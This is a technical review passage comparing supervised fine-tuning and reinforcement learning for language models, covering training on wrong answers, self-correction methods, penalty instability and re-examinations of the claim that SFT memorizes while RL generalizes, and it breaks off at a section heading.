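In these experiments, every token of a wrong answer gets the same penalty, even if only one line is wrong. An older study, *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024), suggests that locating the error makes wrong answers much more useful. The researchers first used SFT to train DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

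Training on the student's own correct solutions worked as well as doubling the number of problems. But a solution can reach the right answer despite an irrelevant or incorrect step, and SFT then teaches that step too. A model trained on correct solutions with such steps deliberately inserted did worse than the SFT model that had generated the solutions.

To use wrong solutions, the researchers turned to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones did not improve on SFT. They then looked for the step where each wrong solution went wrong. They had the model finish the solution several times from each step, and cut it off at the first step from which the model was least likely to reach the right answer. Training on these shortened solutions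 matched SFT trained on about eight times as many problems. The method saves data but not computing time, since it has to generate many extra completions to find each mistake.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses teach a model considerably more than random wrong answers. A near miss shares most of its steps with a correct solution, so comparing the two isolates the error. The paper also cites evidence that plain SFT on wrong solutions can improve results outside the training domain, which suggests that some of the value of wrong solutions comes from their correct steps.

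### Learning to self-correct

Besides avoiding mistakes, a model could learn to correct them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that SFT on examples of a wrong attempt followed by a correct one taught this poorly. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve MATH problems, then told it that there might be an error and asked for a second attempt, without revealing whether the first was right. Before training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, mainly because the model changed correct answers to wrong ones.

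| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| SFT on the model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with correct ones | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| The same pairs, plus pairs of two correct answers | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| SCoRe, the researchers' RL method | 60.0% | 64.4% |

Part of the problem was that SFT taught the model to correct another model's mistakes. During training on fixed pairs, the model got better at correcting first attempts written by the original model but worse at correcting its own. A programming test showed the same pattern. A model trained by SFT on pairs repaired 59.8% of the faulty programs that another model had written, close to the SCoRe model's 60.6%. But when each model revised its own programs, the SFT model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while the SCoRe model's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

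The other problem was that models stopped making real corrections. After SFT on the largest set of pairs, the second attempt never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Ordinary RL had a similar effect, even though it used the model's own mistakes, because a model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards the second attempt while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, with a matching penalty for the reverse. Without the bonus, the gain between attempts on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 2.6. The model therefore needed to train on its own mistakes, but the design of the reward mattered too.

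These models are old, and the SFT data was made without help from a stronger teacher. Later reasoning models often correct themselves within a single chain of thought. Zhu and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K1.5 as evidence that RL can produce this self-reflection using a reward based only on whether the answer is correct. SFT also did better in the 2026 backtracking experiments, where a teacher corrected the student's own faulty reasoning. But most of that gain didn't depend on seeing mistakes, so it is weak evidence that the student learned to correct itself.

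### The costs of penalties

Rewarding an answer can raise its probability only to one, but penalizing an answer from a fixed dataset can lower its log-probability without limit. If training keeps penalizing answer 1, the push on its logit grows from 0.4 when its probability is 0.6 to 0.99 when its probability is 0.01. On-policy training avoids this growing push because the model rarely samples an improbable answer. At a probability of 0.01, the push averaged over samples is only about 0.01.

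Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, showed that training can fail without this protection. They sampled 16 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and trained Llama 3 8B on them with rewards of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. With a plain policy gradient, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs did not state an answer in the required form. Their remedy multiplies each penalty by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one, capped at one, so the penalty shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Training on correct answers alone was also stable but gave substantially lower accuracy. Results were best when correct answers carried only about 10% to 20% of the total weight. Chen and colleagues also found that penalizing wrong answers too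 heavily lowered accuracy, even when the model generated fresh answers throughout training.

Penalizing wrong answers also depends on identifying them correctly. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that recommend the next item to a user. Developers commonly train these models with SFT and then RL. On all five datasets, RL improved the top of the recommendation list but made the right item less likely to appear among the first few hundred candidates, which a second system would then rank. The data record only one next item per user, so RL treats every other candidate as a mistake, including items that users with similar histories chose next. The researchers traced the decline to the penalties on these plausible alternatives. They then added a loss term that preserves the SFT model's ordering of items RL did not sample. This restored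 the longer list to its earlier quality and kept the gain at the top. In mathematics, penalties preserved a model's range of correct solutions because the checker accepted all of them, but when a dataset records only one of many acceptable answers, the same penalties can remove the others.

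## Where does the claim that supervised fine-tuning memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes come from?

The claim comes from the title of a January 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained one model with each method on two small tasks, then changed the rules and tested again. The phrase spread quickly, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one of several later re-examinations, calls it a "prevailing narrative".

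### The card game and the navigation task

In GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. In V-IRL, it follows directions through real city streets, choosing at each point whether to go forward, turn or stop. Each task has a text version, which describes the cards or landmarks in words, and an image version, which shows the cards or street views.

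During training on GeneralPoints, a jack, queen or king counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of them. For an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, one solution under the training rule is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1. Under the test rule that equation is wrong, and a correct one is (13 − 1) ÷ 3 × 6. In V-IRL, the model learned to turn by naming one of eight compass directions, but in the test it had to choose "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right". The prompt stated the current rule each time. These tests are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ from the training data in a known way, while tests under the training rules are in-distribution.

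The researchers first used SFT to teach Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to answer in the required format. They then trained one copy of the resulting model with more SFT and another with RL. For RL they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO that trains a second network to estimate the value of each state. A program called a verifier scored each answer and added a short message to the prompt, for instance that the formula was incorrect. The model could then try again, up to five times per hand in the card game and twice per step in V-IRL.

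SFT and RL had the same compute budget. RL uses much of its compute to generate rollouts, so by the researchers' formula, SFT could train on about three times as many tokens in the card game.

### The results

The researchers also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules fixed. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it on New York routes and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities. The table gives all six out-of-distribution results as percentages.

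| Test | Measure | Start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | Hands solved | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| New card values, images | Hands solved | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| New direction words, text | Steps correct | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| New direction words, images | Steps correct | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Red cards, images | Hands solved | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New cities, images | Routes completed | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

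Every score rose after RL and fell after further SFT, but most of the gap under the new rules comes from the decline after SFT. With new direction words in text, the two final models are 90.5 points apart, and SFT's losses account for 79.5 of those points. In the text card game, RL raised the score by 3.5 points, and the model still failed on 85% of hands. The study is therefore stronger evidence that prolonged SFT can damage a model than that RL teaches general rules.

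The starting model had also been through SFT, yet it got 80.8% of steps right with direction words it had not been trained on. A moderate amount of SFT evidently did not prevent it from following a new rule. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) reproduced the pattern in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, but they objected that a comparison from a single SFT checkpoint misses what happened earlier in training.

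RL's largest gain was in the new cities, where the number of completed routes rose from 3 to 14 out of 18. Eighteen routes is a small sample, but a gain of 11 is unlikely to be due to chance. The previous best system on this benchmark, which relied on GPT-4, had scored 44%, compared with 78% for RL. With images and new direction words, RL got 45% of steps right, but that is almost never enough to finish a route, and neither method completed more than 1% of them.

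In the image version of the card game, RL made the model better at reading the cards, while SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues present this as a by-product of learning to solve the task. RL's reward included explicit visual supervision, since the model lost an extra 1.5 points whenever it misread the cards. Shin (2026), in a review also titled *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, mistakenly says there was none, and for that reason considers the result possibly the most interesting finding.

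SFT did poorly on card images even under the training rule. The researchers did ten more runs with different learning rates and with parts of the network frozen, but none exceeded about 30%. They suspect that SFT focused on the equation tokens, which outnumber the tokens that name the cards. Shin complains that they did little to test this explanation.

Much of the reported generalization in the card game depended on feedback and retries. With the same computing budget, RL raised accuracy under the new card values by 0.48 points when the model had one attempt per hand, 2.15 points with three attempts, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten.

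RL also needed a suitable starting point. Without the initial SFT, every RL run on the text card game failed, even though the model was already instruction-tuned, according to the study's code repository on GitHub (LeslieTrue, 2025). In one example, the model began writing a Python program to search for an equation and ran out of space, so there was no answer to reward. RL also failed to restore the performance of a navigation model that, after too much SFT, got fewer than 1% of steps right with the new direction words.

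### Did the model memorize?

Chu and colleagues define memorization as the capacity to generate "near-exact copies of training examples" when prompted. Shin reads this as a claim about behavior, not about the literal storage of training text that privacy researchers study. But the main experiments measured accuracy under a changed rule, not how closely the answers matched the training examples. A model could fail the card test because it recites stored equations, because it learned sound arithmetic along with the fixed assumption that a king is worth 10, or because it started ignoring the part of the prompt that states the rule.

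One published failure fits the last of these explanations best. The instruction was to turn right to face northwest, and the prompt listed left and right among the permitted turns. The over-trained model picked out the correct instruction but answered "northwest", giving the right direction in the old vocabulary.

This habit may also explain how accuracy could fall as low as 1.3%, even though going forward has the same name under both rules. The routes shown in the paper begin with a turn, and an attempt ends after two wrong answers at the same point. A model that keeps giving compass directions would therefore rarely reach the forward steps, where it should score well.

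In the card game, the model could feasibly have memorized the answers. With face cards worth 10, there are only 715 possible sets of four values, and *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SFT dataset has 800,000 demonstrations. If the hands were drawn at random, training covered practically all of these sets many times, so a good score under the old rule could come from either arithmetic or recall. Testing the model under the old rule on hands held out of training would have helped to separate the two.

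### How the design affects the comparison

Every training prompt stated the same rule in the same words, so an SFT model could ignore that statement without increasing its loss. Lin and colleagues center their re-examination on this point. But the fixed wording can't be the whole explanation, because RL used the same prompts and did not collapse.

The demonstrations also contained no long chain of thought. Each listed the cards and their values and then gave a finished equation, although people usually solve such a puzzle by trying several combinations. The RL model answered in the same format, but it could try another combination after the verifier marked one wrong. The test also allowed retries and counted a hand as solved if any attempt succeeded. RL training had included these retries with feedback, while each SFT demonstration showed a single correct answer with no feedback.

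To check whether this mismatch mattered, Chu and colleagues ran SFT on the text card game with prompts that included earlier wrong attempts and the verifier's messages. Accuracy under the new rule still fell. They conclude that memorization comes from SFT itself and not from its data. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because the new demonstrations varied the history of attempts but still taught only one rule for face cards.

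The test prompt may also have contributed to the low scores. In the example the researchers print for the new card values, the task description gives the jack, queen and king as 11, 12 and 13, but the line on output format still says they count as 10. If the real test used this text, it gave every model contradictory instructions, and the low scores partly reflect which line a model followed.

All these results also come from one model and two simple tasks. Shin notes that the visual part of the card game consists of reading printed numbers, and that the navigation task gives turn-by-turn instructions, so neither requires much planning.

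### From mathematics to other tasks

A second influential study, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked at generalization in a different sense. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models only on mathematics and measured how their other abilities changed. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used about 47,000 problems. For SFT, they had the larger Qwen3-32B write one set of solutions with its long reasoning switched on and another with it off, and kept only those with correct answers. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers.

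They then tested the models on twelve benchmarks in three groups. The second group covers science questions, programming, planning and medical exams. The third covers tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage and following formatting instructions. The table shows average accuracy in percent, calculated from the individual scores. (The paper prints 60.0 for RL in the second group, but the four scores average 51.0.)

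| Benchmarks | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

SFT on long reasoning came close to RL in mathematics but lost more than half of the base model's score on tasks that need little reasoning. It raised the average on other reasoning tasks, but nearly all of the gain came from the planning benchmark, where accuracy rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. Without that benchmark, the average for the other three was 36.6% before training, 37.5% after SFT on long reasoning and 46.2% after RL. In programming, SFT reduced accuracy from 29.7% to 21.9%, while RL raised it to 40.6%.

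Some of the losses probably come from the format of the answers. One benchmark, HaluEval, requires a yes-or-no judgment on whether a text contains made-up content, so guessing should score about 50%. The model trained on long reasoning scored 2.3%, which suggests that it seldom gave an answer the scoring program could read. The base model's 35.7% and the RL model's 40.7% are also below chance. A model that has learned to reason at length about everything may still know the answer to a simple question, but it is worse for a user who asked for one word. The long-reasoning model's accuracy on a test of following instructions also fell, from 69.2% to 42.3%.

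The researchers matched the problems and the number of passes over them, but not the amount of text or the size of the updates. SFT used one solution per problem at a time, while RL generated 16 rollouts per problem, or more than a million over the whole run. SFT also used a learning rate 50 times as high. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT generalizes much better when given as many correct rollouts as RL. The RL model may also have generalized better because its predictions stayed closer to the base model's.

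Huan and colleagues also compared models released by other developers, and trained an SFT counterpart to one of the RL models. For each model they divided its average relative gain on other tasks by its gain in mathematics. On the tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models scored below zero, meaning that they had lost ability, while five of the six RL models scored above zero. The comparison favors RL because all six RL models started from base models, which had more room to improve. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which were already good at such tasks and had more ability to lose. The SFT counterpart and its RL model are better evidence because both started from Qwen3-14B-Base. The SFT model scored −57 and the RL model scored +39, although their training data covered other subjects besides mathematics.

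### An early comparison with images

In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason about pictures. At the time, such models were usually trained with SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model, then with RL. The team built a dataset of about 126,000 demonstrations for SFT and 25,000 questions for RL, and tested on six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic.

SFT alone lowered the models' scores, and more SFT lowered them further. The average score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 31.8% to 21.6% after SFT on 25,000 examples and to 12.7% after all 126,000. GRPO without SFT raised it to 35.4%. With the instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, GRPO alone raised the average from 28.8% to 32.5%, but SFT followed by GRPO lowered it to 19.8%. SFT lowered the final score less when training started from the base version, which reached 30.7% with GRPO alone and 25.7% with SFT followed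 by GRPO. GRPO didn't help the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, which scored 20.5% before it and 20.3% after.

Chen and colleagues argue that SFT taught "pseudo reasoning", in which a model copies phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" without doing useful checking. But their demonstrations were an unusually poor source of visual reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1, which wrote them, cannot process images. It worked from captions written by another model and was told to answer as if it could see the picture. A third model then replaced mentions of the caption with mentions of the image. A model trained on this text learns to describe visual details confidently, whether or not it can make them out.

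SFT and RL also used different training questions. The researchers used the examples in which R1 had expressed doubt or corrected itself, which they considered harder, for RL and left them out of the main SFT set. A separate SFT run on 55,000 such examples did no better, averaging 21.3%. The researchers also cut answers off at 800 tokens in all the tests. SFT on R1's reasoning tends to make answers longer, and in their RL runs the models with prior SFT wrote more than the model without it. An answer cut off before it gave a result would count as wrong, so some of the measured decline may come from longer answers rather than worse reasoning.

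## Does the claim hold with better data and longer training?

The SFT runs behind the claim had disadvantages that have little to do with the SFT loss. Some used one fixed prompt and demonstrations without reasoning, others used poor demonstrations, and most gave SFT far fewer answers to learn from than RL. When later studies removed these disadvantages one or two at a time, SFT generalized much better, and in some tests as well as RL. However, many of the best demonstrations came from models already trained with RL.

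### Prompts that never change

Lin and colleagues repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,981 single Sokoban moves found by a search program and 10,000 card equations. These demonstrations gave only the answer. During training, the Sokoban prompt always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, the prompt gave them new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down.

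Qwen solved 98% of the test puzzles and Llama 92% with the old names, but neither solved any with new names. Lin and colleagues also tracked how often a reply used any of the permitted names. This share was high at the start of training and fell quickly, so the models had been able to follow the new instruction but stopped doing so.

Lin and colleagues explain this with the frozen-prompt hypothesis. Because the stated rule never changes during training, the model learns to produce an answer from the part of the prompt that does change (the board or the cards) and to ignore the rest.

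They tested the hypothesis with a "fake environment", in which the prompt states the new rule but the scoring program still applies the old one. A model that had lost the ability to play would fail there, while a model that ignored the stated rule would do as well as before. Qwen solved 93% of the fake Sokoban puzzles and Llama 90%. In the card game, Llama solved 68% of the fake hands, compared with 71% of ordinary ones. Qwen's card game results don't fit the hypothesis. It solved only 1% of the fake hands but about a quarter of the hands in which face cards really counted as 5 or 7, so the stated rule still had some effect on its answers.

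If the hypothesis is right, varying the prompt should help. In Sokoban, Lin and colleagues used four random words as the names of the moves in each training example. In the card game, they used several sets of values for the face cards. They also tried chain-of-thought demonstrations, with and without varied prompts. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen solved.

| Training | Sokoban, old names | Sokoban, digits as names | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, old values | Cards, face cards worth 5 | Cards, face cards worth 11–13 | Five cards |
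|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| RL after a short SFT run | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts almost completely fixed the problem with renamed moves, and scores in the fake environment fell to zero. They helped much less on the original card test, where face cards were worth 11 to 13 and the share of solved hands rose from 6% to 7%. The varied training prompts used values of 10 or less, so the original test also required arithmetic with numbers the model had not practiced. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures in the original study, but their table supports this only for rule changes that keep the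 difficulty the same.

### Demonstrations that show the reasoning

Adding reasoning to the demonstrations raised the score on the original card test from 6% to 86%, even with a fixed prompt. The lack of reasoning therefore mattered far more in that test than the fixed prompt. One likely reason is that when the model writes out a solution, it has to state what each card is worth before using the number, so it has to refer to the rule. Writing out the solution also lets the model try several combinations before choosing one.

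In Sokoban, the model still needed varied prompts when it was trained on reasoning. When the new names for moves were arbitrary symbols, such as an asterisk for up, Qwen solved 22% of puzzles after SFT on reasoning with a fixed prompt and all of them when the prompts varied. Reasoning helped most on harder tasks, but on the hardest, even the best SFT model solved only 40% of the Sokoban puzzles with two boxes on a larger grid and 29% of the five-card hands.

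The comparison with RL is weaker than it looks in the table. Both models rarely earned a reward at first, so Lin and colleagues started RL from a ten-step SFT run on the reasoning demonstrations. Their Sokoban reward gave full marks only for the move the search program had chosen, so a different but equally good move counted as a mistake. Llama solved just 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after this training, which suggests that the RL run went badly. Lin and colleagues also report no RL run with varied prompts, so the fairest comparison is with SFT on reasoning under a fixed prompt. RL did better with arbitrary symbols (55% against 22%), but SFT did better on most other tests. With five cards, Llama solved 37% of hands after RL, more than after any kind of SFT.

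The original study's setup had also held RL back. In that study, RL solved 15% of text hands with the new card values, compared with 80% for Qwen and 76% for Llama here. The models and prompts differ, but much of the gain probably comes from starting with a model that already reasons in writing.

### The dip at the start of training

Huan and colleagues found that SFT on long mathematical reasoning weakened many other abilities. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* describes a similar experiment with the same base model (Qwen3-14B-Base) and teacher (Qwen3-32B), but longer training. The researchers had the teacher solve mathematics problems, checked the answers with a program and kept 20,480 correct solutions with their full reasoning. The main run made eight passes over this set, in 640 steps of 256 solutions each. The table shows averages over three such runs, in percent except for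 the last row.

| Test | Before training | 20 steps | 80 steps (one pass) | 320 steps | 640 steps (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 14.7 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 61.3 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 60.0 | 63.4 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 65.9 | 68.4 |
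| Tokens per GPQA-Diamond answer | 1,000 | 23,300 | 17,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 |

Most scores fell sharply at first, then recovered and passed their starting level. If the researchers had stopped after one pass, they would have found a large gain in mathematics, small gains in science and programming, and a loss in following instructions, which is close to the usual view of SFT. The model needed about four passes to follow instructions as well as it had at the start.

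The last row suggests that the dip occurred because the model learned to write answers as long as the teacher's before it learned to reason well. After 20 steps, its answers to science questions averaged over 23,000 tokens, and the tests cut answers off at 32,768, so many of them probably never reached a conclusion. In one example from step 40, the model turned a geometry problem into an equation it could not solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and kept going until it ran out of space. At step 640, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, found the error by solving the problem a second way, and finished correctly.

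The dip also appeared at a constant learning rate, so it doesn't depend on the usual practice of lowering the rate during training. Further training did eventually reduce scores broadly, even in mathematics, when the model was trained for 16 passes at twice the learning rate with no reduction over time.

Recovery was less complete in some other model families. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B improved greatly in mathematics and science, but its instruction-following score fell from 55.2% to 42.3% and was still well below its starting level after eight passes. InternLM2.5-20B's instruction-following score fell from 51.1% to 46.9%. Stopping training too early therefore explains much of the reported damage to reasoning in other subjects, but longer training doesn't reliably restore the ability to follow instructions.

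The researchers also tested whether the model needed more passes over the data or just more training steps. They compared eight passes over 2,560 solutions with one pass over all 20,480, so both runs took 640 steps of 32 solutions. Eight passes over the small set gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond and 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one pass over the large set gave 46.8% and 48.0%. If SFT were mainly memorizing, repetition should have made generalization worse. The researchers suggest that long reasoning is hard to fit, so a model learns little from a solution it sees only once.

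### What the demonstrations contain

The same study compared four datasets of about 20,000 examples, again with eight passes each. One had the verified solutions with their reasoning. Another kept only the short worked solution that followed the reasoning. A third used the same problems with human-written solutions of uneven quality, some of which skip steps. The fourth had no mathematics problems at all. Its examples showed Qwen3-32B reasoning about Countdown, a game much like the card game, in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B-Base in percent. (The paper gives two starting scores for GPQA-Diamond, 44.1 here and 41.8 in the tables that follow training over time.)

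| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Verified solutions with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Long reasoning about Countdown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Human solutions of uneven quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

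Training on a children's number game raised the model's score on graduate-level science questions by about nine points. The game contains no science, so the improvement must come from habits such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result and going back after a failed attempt. Training on the game also raised the model's competition mathematics score far more than training on thousands of short solutions to real mathematics problems. The model therefore did more than memorize its demonstrations, since memorization alone would not have improved its scores outside the game.

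Training on the human solutions lowered nearly every score, and the model recovered little with further training. Anyone who tested SFT with this dataset alone would conclude that SFT generalizes badly, and the researchers note that several earlier studies used the dataset. They attribute the lower scores to the quality of the solutions. Style may also matter, because text from Qwen3-32B is probably closer than human text to what another Qwen model would write. The experiment can't separate the effects of quality and style.

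The benefit of long reasoning also depended on the model being trained. With the same verified solutions and the same training, GPQA-Diamond scores rose by about 23 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but fell from 14.3% to 9.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Training the smaller model on the same solutions without the reasoning raised its score to 27.1%. With the reasoning included, this model, the smallest, also got worse at mathematics and programming, although it gained almost 12 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Its answers stayed very long to the end of training. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of space.

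A model's size alone doesn't determine how well the training transfers. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than any of these Qwen models but started with lower scores than Qwen3-14B-Base. Training on Countdown reasoning raised its score on a set of mathematics problems by less than a point, while Qwen3-14B-Base gained almost 14. The researchers argue that the game teaches a procedure, and that a model needs enough knowledge from pretraining to use it on other tasks.

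### As many answers as RL

In a typical comparison, SFT trains on one solution per problem, while RL trains on many rollouts. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* tests how much this difference matters. The researchers used GRPO, an RL method, to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with eight rollouts per problem. This raised the model's average score on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8.

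For SFT, they took solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger outside model, and from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained with RL. They first used about 15,000 correct solutions, one per problem, and then about 39,000, the number of correct rollouts that RL had produced. Finally, they added about 98,000 rollouts with wrong answers to reach the 138,000 that RL had used in total. The table shows the average scores for the smallest and largest datasets.

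| Source of the solutions | About 15,000 | About 138,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained copy of Qwen2.5-7B | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained copy, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

SFT on 39,000 correct solutions scored only slightly below RL, according to the paper. These solutions presumably came from the RL-trained copy, since SFT on even 138,000 solutions from Qwen3-14B fell far below RL. Training on wrong answers as well closed the remaining gap, perhaps because they contain some correct steps.

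The best mixture scored 0.6 points more than RL, but the two are effectively tied, because each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone and the researchers trained each model only once. The paper presents the difference as SFT generalizing better. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture took half its solutions from each source and scored 42.6, while RL scored 42.5. Some outside solutions seem to help or at least do no harm. With 15,000 solutions, the best mixture had 30% from Qwen3-14B and scored 40.1.

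Three of the twelve benchmarks also account for about four fifths of RL's average gain. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. Random guessing should score about 10% because each question has ten options, so the base model was probably failing to give its answers in a form the scoring program could read. After SFT on 15,000 solutions from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1%, which a lack of knowledge can hardly explain. Without MMLU-Pro and its close variant MMLU-Pro+, the averages are 37.5 before training, 44.7 after RL and 44.5 after SFT on the best mixture of 15,000 solutions. Most of the gap between RL and SFT that the larger datasets had to close therefore came from two related tests, and may have had more to do with answer format than with reasoning.

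To check that the extra data mattered and not just the extra computation, the researchers trained for three passes on the 39,000 correct solutions, and for two, four or eight passes on smaller samples of the full set. All these runs generalized worse than one pass over the 138,000. This seems to conflict with the finding that eight passes over 2,560 solutions beat one pass over 20,480, but the two studies used different learning rates and different kinds of text. The solutions in the earlier comparison were long chains of thought from another model, which are hard to fit in one pass. If solutions from a model's own RL-trained copy are easier to fit, training on new ones would help more than repeating old ones. Neither study tested this explanation.

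The researchers think that larger datasets help because they include more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, and it identified 138, from modular arithmetic to coloring arguments. They then removed solutions that used the rarer methods and trained again. On MMLU-Pro, the new model used rare methods 455 times instead of 550, and the number of correct answers that used them fell from 108 to 40. The paper doesn't report how this affected the overall score.

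They also proved a version of this idea for a very small network with a single attention layer. Each question has $K$ correct methods, one common and the others rare in the demonstrations, and the test asks for one particular method. SFT almost always succeeds on methods that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations, but at most half the time on those that make up $1/K$ or less. RL learns every method about equally well. However, the proof assumes RL uses the exact average reward over all possible answers, so a rare method always contributes to the update. In practice, RL has to sample a method before it can learn from it. With limited rollouts, it can settle on a few common solutions, as Zhu and colleagues saw when they rewarded only correct answers.

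### Examples that are too hard

SFT and RL differ in which examples they learn from most, as well as in how much data they use. GRPO skips problems whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, while SFT makes its largest updates on answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, argue that GRPO's automatic filtering accounts for much of RL's advantage.

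They tested the idea on models that process images. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B name the object in each training photograph eight times. They called a photograph easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT separately on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard photographs. The table shows accuracy in percent on ordinary photographs and on two out-of-distribution sets.

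| SFT data | Ordinary photographs | Art and drawings | Photographs chosen to mislead classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Training on medium and hard examples worked equally well for the training task, but hard examples lowered scores on art and drawings by 14 points, and by 9 points in a 3-billion-parameter model. The effect was much smaller in a second task, locating the object that a phrase described. There, hard examples lowered the smaller model's out-of-distribution scores by 1.3 and 3.5 points and changed the larger model's by less than one point.

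Lu and colleagues report that SFT on the full training set without its hard examples generalized better than GRPO. Finding the hard examples requires sampling eight answers per example, so the method uses part of RL's procedure, but the updates are ordinary SFT. Similarly, in the Qwen2.5-7B study, SFT on the roughly 10,000 problems the model had solved at least once during RL generalized better than SFT on about 15,000 that included unsolved ones.

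It is less clear why hard examples do harm. The scoring accepted only the dataset's exact one-word label, so the model may have recognized some of the "hard" objects but called them something else. SFT would then have been teaching it the dataset's vocabulary. Filtering out hard examples also sacrifices one of SFT's advantages, since demonstrations are most useful where the model would never find the answer on its own. This mattered little in the photograph task, because the model learned as much from medium examples as from hard ones.

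### Demonstrations from models trained with RL

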